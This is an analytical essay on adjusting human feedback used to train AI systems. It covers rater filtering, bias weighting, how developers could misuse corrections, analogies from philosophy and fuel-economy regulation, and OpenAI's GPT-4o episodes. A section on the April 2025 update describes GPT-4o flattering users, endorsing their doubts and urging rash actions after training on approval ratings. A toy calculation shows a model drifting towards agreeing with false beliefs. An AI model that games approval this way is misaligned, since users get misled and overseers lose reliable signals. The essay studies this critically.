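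To see whether this changes verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in their appendix are hard to reconcile with this figure. Compared with votes from all raters, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% combines the two filters, and dropping the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11%. Either way, the choice of raters changed a substantial number of verdicts.

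Strict raters may look consistent because their scores bunch up at the top of the scale. The ratio partly allows for this by comparing each rater's variation within a theme with her own total variation, so someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 gets no automatic advantage. Suppose a lenient rater scores five severe prompts at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five mild ones at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater adds 40 points to each of these scores, up to the maximum of 100. She gives every severe prompt 100, so her ratio for that theme is zero. Her scores for the mild prompts now make up more of her total variation, so her ratio for that theme rises. Her average ratio across the two themes is 0.225, against 0.205 for the lenient rater, which makes her look slightly less consistent. With a second severe theme like the first, her average is lower than the lenient rater's, at 0.184 against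 0.233, and she looks more consistent. The top of the scale can therefore make strict raters look more consistent when most themes are severe, as they may well be in a dataset about harm. Recalculating the ratios from prompts that nearly everyone scores in the middle of the scale would show how much of the correlation this explains.

A more serious problem is that prompts on the same theme differ. One self-harm prompt in PluriHarms asks which household items people misuse, so that the asker can avoid the risks. A rater who gives this 10, and gives 95 to a request for methods, has distinguished between two very different requests, but doing so raises her ratio. A rater who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm gets a ratio of zero. The filter may therefore remove people who read carefully and keep people who react to the topic. This would also help explain why the "consistent" raters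 were stricter, since someone who scores by topic gives high scores to harmless prompts on alarming subjects.

Ghafouri and colleagues have other evidence of instability, including raters who scored nearly identical requests very differently, so some of the raters they would drop probably are unreliable. They also accept that a strict filter may exclude valid judgments, and that nobody has shown whether filtering by this ratio improves a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other characteristics barely predicted inconsistency. A developer could therefore drop the inconsistent raters and not notice that the group's standard of harm had changed, because its demographic make-up had stayed almost the same.

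Scoring repeated prompts would give a fairer test than comparing different ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting the variance in scores into measurement error, which they would estimate from raters who contradict themselves, and stable differences between people. A developer could then give less weight to the measurement error and leave the stable differences unchanged.

### Disagreement as information

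Ordinary RLHF discards much of the information about how much raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues, write that developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice and often remove or downweight the comparisons on which raters disagree most. The resulting score does not show whether a judgment was contested. If five raters vote 5–0 on one comparison and 3–2 on another, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice gives both the same label.

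Zhang and colleagues study diverging preferences, where raters disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the data, such as the timing of the failed job interview. Suppose 60% of raters imagine that the interview ended an hour ago, and 90% of them prefer the sympathetic reply. The other 40% imagine another interview tomorrow, and only 20% of them prefer that reply. Overall, 62% of raters prefer the sympathetic reply.

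A developer might think the 38% who chose practical criticism were careless, or suspect that the majority were biased towards warmth. Correcting for either would change the score without accounting for why the raters disagreed. If the developer knew which situation a rater had in mind, they would gain an extra 0.39 bits of information about her choice, nearly as much as they would get from one answer by the rater who is wrong 10% of the time. The system could then reply differently in the two situations, or ask when the next interview is.

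Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A developer could take a wide range as a sign that an answer pleases some people and not others. But with only one vote from each rater, the developer can't tell a divided population from one with mild preferences, and Lamparth and colleagues, citing the same work, say that a larger sample does not solve this. To tell the two apart, the developer needs several judgments from each rater, or a note of what each had in mind, and can use them only if nobody has already reduced the votes to a majority label.

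## How a correction procedure can be used to discard unwelcome judgments

A developer could discard useful judgments on purpose as well as by accident. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback, but they don't describe how. Suppose a chatbot company shows 1,000 raters two answers to a user who wonders whether she needs its paid plan. One answer recommends the paid plan, and the other says the free one is enough. If 600 raters prefer the second answer, the company has a financial reason to find fault with their judgment. It can then use a correction for bias to get the result it wants without forging any votes.

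### Choices that give the corrector power

The developer first has to decide which influences count as biases. Horter and colleagues left out the CogBias questions on stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias rather than a cognitive one. The distinction is reasonable, but it affects whose judgments count. A rater who prefers cautious advice because she minds losing money may have her ratings heavily discounted, while one who prefers an answer because it fits a stereotype may not. The company in the example could call a reluctance to pay "loss aversion" and leave the appeal of a sales pitch off its list of biases.

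The developer also chooses who or what detects the biases. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used a version of Mistral-7B, the same small model they were training. It compared the two answers and estimated which was more biased, without any information about the rater, such as how long she took or what she knew. Everyone who picked the same answer to a question therefore got the same D, the estimated probability of bias, whatever their reasons. A developer who can make the detector rate an answer as more biased can reduce the weight given to the judgments of everyone who prefers it.

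Horter and colleagues tested how well their method works with a poor judge. They added random noise to the judge's scores until it identified the more biased answer only 57% of the time, down from 83%. By their measure, the weights still did more good than harm on average. But the test doesn't cover a judge that slightly favours the company's own products, because that judge's errors would lean in one direction instead of being random.

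The steepness k and the threshold θ in the weighting formula determine how much a suspicion reduces a rater's weight. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, one rater with a D of 0.2 carries as much weight as about 20 raters with a D of 0.8, so the reward model scores the two answers about equally when she disagrees with all 20. If the judge's scores stayed the same, she would carry as much weight as only 1.4 of them with θ at 0.9, but 109 with θ at 0.3. At the settings Horter and colleagues used for CogBias, she would carry as much weight as about 160,000.

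A much weaker suspicion can reverse an ordinary majority. Suppose the judge gives a D of 0.55 to the 600 choices for the free plan and 0.45 to the 400 choices for the paid plan, which is little better than guessing. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, the weights add up to 227 for the free plan and 249 for the paid plan, so the reward model gives the higher score to the answer most raters rejected.

Horter and colleagues set the threshold for their smaller dataset at the median of the judge's scores, which stops a developer from picking a convenient number. But half the scores always lie above the median, so the method would treat about half the answers as suspect even if the raters were hardly biased.

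A perfect detector can still produce a misleading result if the developer uses it on only one side. Suppose a third of the raters on each side answered carelessly. If the company removes all their votes, 400 votes remain for the free plan and 267 for the paid one, so the free plan still has 60%. If it examines only the 600 votes for the free plan and removes the 200 careless ones, the plans tie at 400 each. Every vote it removed was careless, so someone who checked only the removals would find nothing wrong.

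### Unequal votes and exaggerated ratings

Most voting rules count every ballot equally, a principle that social choice theorists call anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues explain that under this principle, the result should stay the same if two voters swap ballots before handing them in. A developer who gives less weight to raters with a poor record violates anonymity, because the result then depends on who cast each vote.

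Horter and colleagues' weights technically pass, since they depend on the choice and not on the person. But they still don't count each person equally. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a rater who picks an answer with a D of 0.8 has a twentieth of the influence of one who picks an answer with a D of 0.2, and she can regain the rest only by changing her answer.

Unequal weights are sometimes justified. Conitzer and colleagues mention that some raters may be more experienced, and that others may have influenced one another, so their judgments are less independent. They point to work on weighted majority voting by the economists Nitzan and Paroush, which covers independent raters choosing between two answers that are equally likely beforehand to be the right one. The most accurate rule then gives each rater a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the rater is right. Someone who is right 90%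 of the time should count 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. Calculating these weights requires a record of right and wrong answers, so the rule works only for questions of fact.

Raters who know how a developer combines their scores may also misreport them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people score a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so their honest scores average 5. If the first rater gives it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her own view. The median would be 6 in both cases. A rater who only wants the median to be close to the score she believes is right can never gain by reporting a different one.

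Raters who expect a correction face a similar temptation. If a rater knows that the developer takes two points off every sympathetic reply, she can give one an 8 when she thinks it deserves a 6. If many raters do this, the preference for sympathy will look stronger, and the developer may increase the correction.

Using the median removes this temptation only if the developer leaves the votes alone. Suppose the developer decides that the two raters who gave the response a 6 were biased, and cuts each of their weights to a quarter. Together they have half a vote against one full vote, so the weighted median drops to 3, which the rater who wanted a 3 could not have achieved by lying.

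### Bad faith and honest self-deception

A manager at the company might know that most users don't need the paid plan but still lower the threshold until the ratings favour it. This is deliberate abuse and may leave evidence, such as an email or a setting changed after the results came in.

Another employee could produce the same result honestly. She believes in the paid plan, so the ratings surprise her and she looks for an explanation. She finds some hasty and confused votes among the 600 for the free plan, as she would in any large set of human judgments. The other 400 votes didn't surprise her, so she never looks at them. She has run the one-sided check from the earlier example and believes she has improved the data.

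Asking a sincere employee to watch for her own biases may not help much. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people consider themselves less prone to many biases than the average person. Participants who had rated themselves above average on various traits read that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, but most still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. A team that looks for bias in other people's judgments has little protection against missing its own, especially if everyone on the team wants the same result. Rules against dishonesty won't catch an employee who is sincere, so safeguards have to apply to her actions rather than her intentions.

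### Berlin's "real" self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a political version of this danger in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". One concept is freedom from interference by others, and the other is being one's own master. People who hold the second concept may divide a person into a higher, rational self that ought to be in charge and a lower self full of impulses and errors. Someone else can then claim to know what the higher self wants. Berlin warned that rulers who think this way can ignore people's actual wishes, and even oppress them, in the name of their "real" selves.

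This higher self resembles the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise in economics, and the "true" preference in RLHF can play the same role.

Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something for their own good may sometimes benefit them. He objected to the further claim that they are not being forced at all, because their real selves have agreed. A developer can respect this distinction by saying, "We gave these judgments less weight because we think they lead to bad advice", so that raters can argue about the advice. If it instead says, "This is what you really wanted", it can treat their objections as more evidence of bias.

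Discounting a click is far less serious than political oppression, and a rater who objects can usually stop rating. But Berlin's warning is about the form of the argument, and it applies most strongly when no evidence could show that the corrector is wrong. An encyclopaedia can disprove a developer's claim that raters missed a false date, but the claim that raters' real selves want less sympathy is much harder to disprove.

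### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Respecting what people say they want can also fail them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference results from his limited options, so it seems a poor reason not to give him grapes. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate decision to want less.

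The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than men and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance doesn't make the arrangement just. She judges people's situations both by what they say they want and by whether they have certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings.

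Raters can adapt in a similar way. Suppose people who speak a language that chatbots handle badly give a clumsy translation four points out of five because they have never seen a better one. A developer who accepts those scores as they are has no reason to improve the system for these speakers, so discounting the scores would serve the speakers' interests.

Correcting for resignation could lead developers to discard judgments that reflect a rater's values. For example, a rater might prefer advice that encourages a woman to make peace with her husband's family. The rater may have resigned herself to a life with few alternatives, or she may think that family ties are worth a great deal of trouble. A developer in another country could easily mistake her values for resignation.

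In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that people who live with deprivation can usually still reflect on their lives, and that outsiders often misread a sensible compromise as acceptance of harm. A woman who eats less than her husband may be protecting a marriage on which her children depend. Khader wants development workers who suspect that people have adapted to deprivation to talk to them rather than decide for them. The AI developer can do something similar by showing the raters a good translation and asking them to score the clumsy one again. If their scores fall, they have corrected their own judgment. No single example would settle the question about family ties, so the developer has much weaker grounds for discounting anyone's judgment on it.

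It also matters who gains from the correction. A better translation gives raters more than they asked for at the developer's expense, while correcting the ratings of the paid plan costs users money and benefits the company that corrects them.

### The dispute over fuel economy

US energy regulation shows how much can depend on whether officials think people are making a mistake. In 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed stricter standards for cars and light trucks of model years 2017 to 2025. Gayer and Viscusi (2012), in *Overriding Consumer Preferences with Energy Regulations*, examined the agencies' own estimates, shown here in billions of dollars:

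| | NHTSA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 177 | 192 |
| Total benefits | 521 | 613 |
| Private benefits to buyers | 441 (85%) | 534 (87%) |
| All other benefits | 80 | 79 |

Most of the private benefits were fuel savings, which buyers could often have gotten without regulation by choosing a more efficient car. Gayer and Viscusi argue that someone who passes up the efficient car usually gets something she values more, such as acceleration, legroom or a lower price. If so, the agencies should not have counted her fuel savings as a benefit of overruling her. The other benefits, including $46 billion in each estimate from lower carbon dioxide emissions, came to less than half the costs.

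The agencies suggested that buyers might lack information, think too little about the distant future, or fail to notice fuel savings in the showroom, and that loss aversion might make them give more weight to the higher price now than to the savings later. But NHTSA acknowledged that it might have missed some costs, such as the loss of features that buyers value. It could not explain conclusively why people were not already buying more efficient cars, and EPA called this "a conundrum from an economic perspective".

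Gayer and Viscusi are right that this is weak evidence for overruling millions of purchases. Counting all the fuel savings as gains assumes that buyers had no good reason for their choices. But the agencies didn't need to assume that much, because on either agency's figures the benefits would have matched the costs if just over a fifth of the private savings were real gains. The dispute should therefore have been about how mistaken buyers were, which neither side had measured.

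The agencies also looked for mistakes in only one direction. Gayer and Viscusi point out that some people may buy a Toyota Prius to show their neighbours that they care about the environment, which behavioural economists might also call irrational. They attribute such blind spots to "mission myopia", in which officials responsible for energy efficiency come to see it as the only thing that matters, and this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

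Telling people about the savings does not always change their minds. Gayer and Viscusi cite a poll about an earlier proposal that would in effect have eliminated top-loading washing machines. People opposed it by 6 to 1, and still opposed it by 2.6 to 1 after hearing that the new machines cost less to run. Some of what looked like a mistake was a difference in circumstances, because many of them washed fewer loads than the regulators had assumed and so would have saved less.

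In 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the research institute Resources for the Future, the agency had counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life in 2024, but now counted only the first two and a half years. EPA argued that the standards forced people to adopt technologies they disliked, and that this cost cancelled out most of the later savings. Resources for the Future calls the cut-off arbitrary. It calculates that EPA in effect put the cost to buyers at $665 billion, while its own model of what buyers want put it at $114 billion.

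*EPA's Deregulatory Claim Doesn't Survive Its Own Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, shows how each side interprets the same behaviour. A fully rational buyer would pay up to $600 more for a given improvement in fuel economy, but many buyers pay only $130 more. EPA takes the $130 as a sign that buyers already account for fuel costs. The Niskanen Center attributes the $470 difference to short-sightedness, and says this short-sightedness is what makes the standards beneficial.

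Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads us to expect this sort of disagreement, because what people pay cannot show by itself whether they are making a mistake. EPA also had new forecasts of fuel prices and had to allow for the end of subsidies for electric cars, but neither could show whether buyers were mistaken. An agency that can assume either that buyers are mistaken or that they are not has a lot of control over the result, although this assumption does not determine all of it. The largest item in the dispute over the repeal is $1.4 trillion of climate damage, which Resources for the Future counted and EPA did not.

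### Who profits from a bias left alone

Refusing to correct for a bias can serve someone's interests just as well as correcting for it. In the model from Resources for the Future, the repeal raises vehicle manufacturers' profits by $864 billion through 2050 and leaves consumers $170 billion worse off after they pay for the extra fuel. If buyers are short-sighted, deferring to their choices benefits the companies that sell them cars.

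AI developers have similar opportunities. A company whose income depends on how often users come back has a reason to leave a bias towards flattery in its feedback, and can describe this as respect for users' choices. A company that charges by the word has a reason not to ask whether raters prefer long answers out of habit. Outsiders can exploit uncorrected feedback too. On a public website, one person may vote many times under different names, and a business could organise votes for answers that recommend its products. Simply counting all the votes doesn't meet a standard for voting rules that Conitzer and colleagues mention, false-name-proofness, under which nobody can gain by using several accounts.

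Inaction is also harder to audit. A developer who corrects feedback has to write a rule or at least run some code, which somebody can later inspect, while one who notices a profitable bias and does nothing may leave no record of that decision.

Still, raters can do more about an uncorrected bias than about a correction that discounts their votes. If users realise that a chatbot is flattering them, they can start voting against flattery, and uncorrected feedback will reflect the change. Raters whose votes count for a twentieth as much have far less influence. This is a reason to be stricter about corrections than about leaving feedback alone, but users who never notice the flattery can't vote against it. Developers should therefore have to explain why they left a known bias uncorrected, as well as why they corrected one.

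### Safeguards and their gaps

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice only when the person clearly misunderstood the options, which would be a demanding safeguard. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His looking the wrong way is clear evidence that he did not choose to be hit. An article on the London School of Economics blog similarly argues that inconsistent choices should all stand unless there are specific grounds, such as a false belief, for calling one of them a mistake.

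Horter and colleagues' judge would not meet this standard for CogBias, because it scored the answers and had no information about what the rater had understood. The company with the paid plan would have to show, for example, that raters were wrong about what the free plan includes. This requirement would rule out many convenient corrections. But the company could still quiz only the raters who preferred the free plan, or define "misunderstanding" so broadly that it includes failing to appreciate the paid one.

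A developer can also name the biases, the detector and the threshold before collecting any ratings, so that it can't later lower the threshold because it dislikes the results. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue more generally that theorists must be explicit about the values they use to define a person's welfare. Stating them in advance makes them easier to challenge. But a developer with years of earlier ratings can predict which corrections will favour it and announce those. It may also discover a serious bias that nobody had listed, so it needs a way to revise the list, and this gives it back some discretion. If the rule is published, raters can also learn how to get round it. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to vote strategically when they don't know the voting rule, but that nobody can rely on keeping it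 secret.

Applying every test to both sides would have prevented the tie between the free plan and the paid one. The developer can also check the detector by swapping the plans. If a confident tone makes a vote for the free plan suspect, it should make a vote for the paid plan equally suspect. A test applied to both sides can still affect them unequally. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the careless votes for the free plan but only 30% of those for the paid plan, perhaps because it learned from the company's own advertising. With 200 careless votes for the free plan and 133 for the paid one, it removes 180 and 40. The free plan's share falls from 60% to 54%, even though the company examined everyone.

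If the developer keeps the raw judgments, someone can later undo a bad correction or try a better one. This protects against mistakes more than against abuse, since the developer can refuse to show the data to outsiders. Releasing the data may reveal private conversations, and millions of people may have used the system before anyone reanalyses it. The raw data also leaves out any questions the developer chose not to ask.

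Publishing results with and without the correction lets readers see how much depends on it. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) does this for the vehicle standards. For each of two sets of fuel prices, it gives one result that counts all fuel costs and another that counts only the first two and a half years. Yet EPA's announcement (2026) gave a figure of over $1.3 trillion in savings, and most people will never open the technical report. The comparison also can't show which result is right, because the uncorrected one may contain a serious bias.

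A full comparison means training the AI system twice, which is expensive. It would be cheaper for the developer to publish how many comparisons the correction reversed and which kinds of answer gained from it. In the example, readers would learn that the correction had turned a 60% majority for the free plan into a higher score for the paid one. They could ask why, but the company could still train on the corrected ratings.

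Lastly, raters could have a right of appeal. The developer would tell a rater which of her judgments it had discounted and why, and an independent reviewer would decide whether to restore them. This follows Khader's advice to talk to people before overruling them. But someone who earns a few cents for each judgment has little reason to spend an hour defending one, and may worry that she will lose future work if she complains. Ordinary users won't appeal if they don't know that the developer discounted their votes. The people who do appeal may not be typical. A persuasive defence also proves little, since some of Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier.

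Independent reviewers also need the power to stop a correction. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget reviews major regulations. Its guidance said buyers could be expected to pay for fuel economy that was worth more than it cost, so there was no apparent market failure to correct. Gayer and Viscusi report that the agencies still counted hundreds of billions of dollars in fuel savings in their proposal, and the office let it go ahead.

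## Cases in which AI developers followed, screened or overruled feedback

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had to decide publicly how far to trust its users' judgment. In April 2025 it trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' approval and had to withdraw it within days. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back after users protested, and retired it for good six months later. A case from 2022 concerns the paid raters whose judgments helped train the company's early models.

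### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second and fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial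 by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief 0.5 lower than correcting it, while the thumbs data score agreeing 1 higher. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, the combined reward still favours the correction by 0.2. If they have 40%, it favours agreement by 0.1. In the idealised model of training from Shapira and colleagues, with s at 5, a system that began by agreeing 30% of the time would end up agreeing 14% of the time with the first weighting and 41% with the second. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to users' approval would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they would make the system agree with false beliefs more often.

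When OpenAI tested the combined update, the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy either, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, discourages it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

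The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had been used in training. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will do well in such a trial because of that bias. The testers judged the model on a different basis. OpenAI never accused them of bias, but it treated their view as merely subjective and gave it the least weight, although it was the only judgment against the launch.

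In fairness to OpenAI, testers' vague feeling that something is off is a weak reason to hold back a product. Testers may well have felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and the company has not published how often this happens.

After the launch, OpenAI decided that the users' feedback had been biased, because it "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This correction is easier to defend than most, because the company was applying a standard it had already published, and few people would say on reflection that they want a chatbot to urge them into rash decisions. Users also had some influence, since their feedback helped alert OpenAI over the weekend. But people who liked the new version had no say in its withdrawal. Outsiders also can't check the diagnosis, because neither post-mortem gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the results of the trial or the number of testers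 who had doubts.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good, which would give testers' judgment the weight it lacked in April. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It planned an early testing phase that users could join, a choice of default personalities, and a way of using feedback that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Giving weight to long-term satisfaction may help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it is still a measure of approval, and a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it for a long time.

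### The removal of GPT-4o and the protest

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reported the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that OpenAI had given no notice period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the model for subscribers, and he later said they would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

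Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman returned to the subject in a post that he described as his current thinking and not yet an official position, according to the transcription by Kellogg (2025). He conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. But he also worried about users who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)", a passage quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quoted another line, about pushing back on users to make sure they get "what they really want".

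That last phrase is very close to the claim Berlin warned about, that someone else knows what a person's real self wants. The words "however they define it" soften it because they let the user set the standard. She could in principle reply that the chatbot serves her well-being as she defines it.

The company acted on its concern in September, when the head of ChatGPT announced that the system might switch to a different model for a message if the conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o for its warmth in such conversations could therefore lose access to it during them.

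### Attachment as a distortion

Attachment may have distorted the protesting users' judgment. People will want to keep a model that is very good at making them feel understood, whether or not it is good for them. If so, their opposition to its removal is weak evidence of its value, just as the thumbs-up ratings were weak evidence that the April update was an improvement.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the users' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a suicidal user and one with a teenager who harms herself, and ran each of them five times with three models. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on clinical criteria. These are the average scores for the oldest and newest models:

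| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In the early part of the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy. If they are right, some users were mourning a model that would have been slower to detect when they were in danger, and they could hardly have seen this fault for themselves.

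The study is weaker evidence about the users than about the models. Its empathy scale measures whether a reply recognises and validates feelings, but someone who calls a model cold may mean its tone or rhythm, as the researchers acknowledge. Every average empathy score was close to 9, which left little room for a difference to show. The researchers also used the versions OpenAI provides to software developers, which may not match the GPT-4o that people knew from ChatGPT, and they compared GPT-4o with the smallest model of the new generation. By their own figures, the newer model was more willing to give advice that a professional should give, so it was not safer in every respect.

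OpenAI's evidence has a different limitation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations of this kind. But OpenAI had decided which answers were undesired and had trained the new model to encourage people towards real-world relationships, so the model did better by that standard. The result doesn't show whether users who relied on GPT-4o were worse off for it, or would come to think so.

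### Attachment as a reason

On the other reading, the users had a legitimate preference, and calling it dependency was a way to ignore them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

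Many users objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the language of grief. The share using the language of rights or fair treatment was highest, at 52%, in posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. The figures show that a good part of the protest was about who gets to decide, a complaint that diagnosing users with unhealthy attachment doesn't address. They can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest.

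Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted them. Nearly 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
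| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Users also made demands, and in 13% of the posts that did so they objected to being stigmatised, for example as addicted or delusional, or to having their posts dismissed as spam. They had some grounds for this, since *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, said of users mourning the model that "These people need help". The post was more sympathetic to a subscriber who had used different models for different tasks and lost them all overnight. Wu also reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon.

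These counts cover only people who felt strongly enough to post, some of them many times, so they don't show what most users wanted. The sorting is also provisional. A human researcher has checked only the sorting by reason, on 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement. The stigma figure comes from the sorting by demand, which nobody has yet checked in this way.

### What would decide between the two readings

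Attachment does not by itself show that someone is making a mistake. People stay with a doctor they know when a better-qualified one is available, and we don't usually call this a bias. OpenAI defines emotional reliance more narrowly than attachment, using signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

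Even that small figure may include many people who are well. OpenAI points out that a search for something rare has to accept false alarms. If 1,000 in every million users are harmfully attached, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will flag 800 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Such a detector is accurate enough for a rough estimate, but not for deciding whose opinion of a model to discount.

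OpenAI has not published how many of the protesters met its definition, so neither reading is established for the protesters as a group. Both may be true of one person, since a lonely user may be wrong about what GPT-4o does for her but right that the company should have warned her. Judging what GPT-4o does for her requires evidence about her life. The best evidence would be former users' views, some months later, on whether the attachment was good for them, though their answers might reflect a new habit as much as a clearer view. Wu's posts stop about six weeks after the final retirement, and Lai's stop in August 2025.

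### The retirement in February 2026

OpenAI eventually ended the dispute by withdrawing GPT-4o, giving users 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The notice said that the company had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its warmth. It added that their feedback had shaped the personality of two later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users could now also adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. The notice did not mention emotional reliance.

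So OpenAI followed some of the feedback and overruled the rest without claiming that users were mistaken about what they wanted. Berlin would have preferred this to the language of Altman's post. But the 0.1% figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Altman had restored the model in August for paying users only, and it is unclear from the notice whether the 0.1% is a share of subscribers or of all users. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o less attractive by moving emotional conversations to other models.

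Users had no formal way to contest any of this. In August, public protest brought the model back in about a day, but it failed in February, even though posting peaked around the retirement. Some people tried to rebuild the model for themselves, according to the headline *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through its service for software developers, but Wu notes that on 17 February the company withdrew the version there that was closest to ChatGPT's. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024.

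### Choosing the raters

A developer can also choose whose judgments to use before collecting any. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also marked the candidates' written answers to delicate prompts and asked which groups' sensitive topics each candidate felt able to recognise. They had no strict pass mark, but they looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels.

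A candidate's agreement with the researchers depends on both accuracy and shared taste. Suppose a test has 20 comparisons, of which 14 have a clearly better answer and 6 are matters of taste. A candidate who gets all 14 right but disagrees with the researchers on the other 6 scores 70% and fails. A candidate who shares their tastes but gets 3 of the 14 wrong scores 85% and passes. The developer would then have selected the less accurate rater. It could avoid this by scoring candidates only on the comparisons with a clearly better answer.

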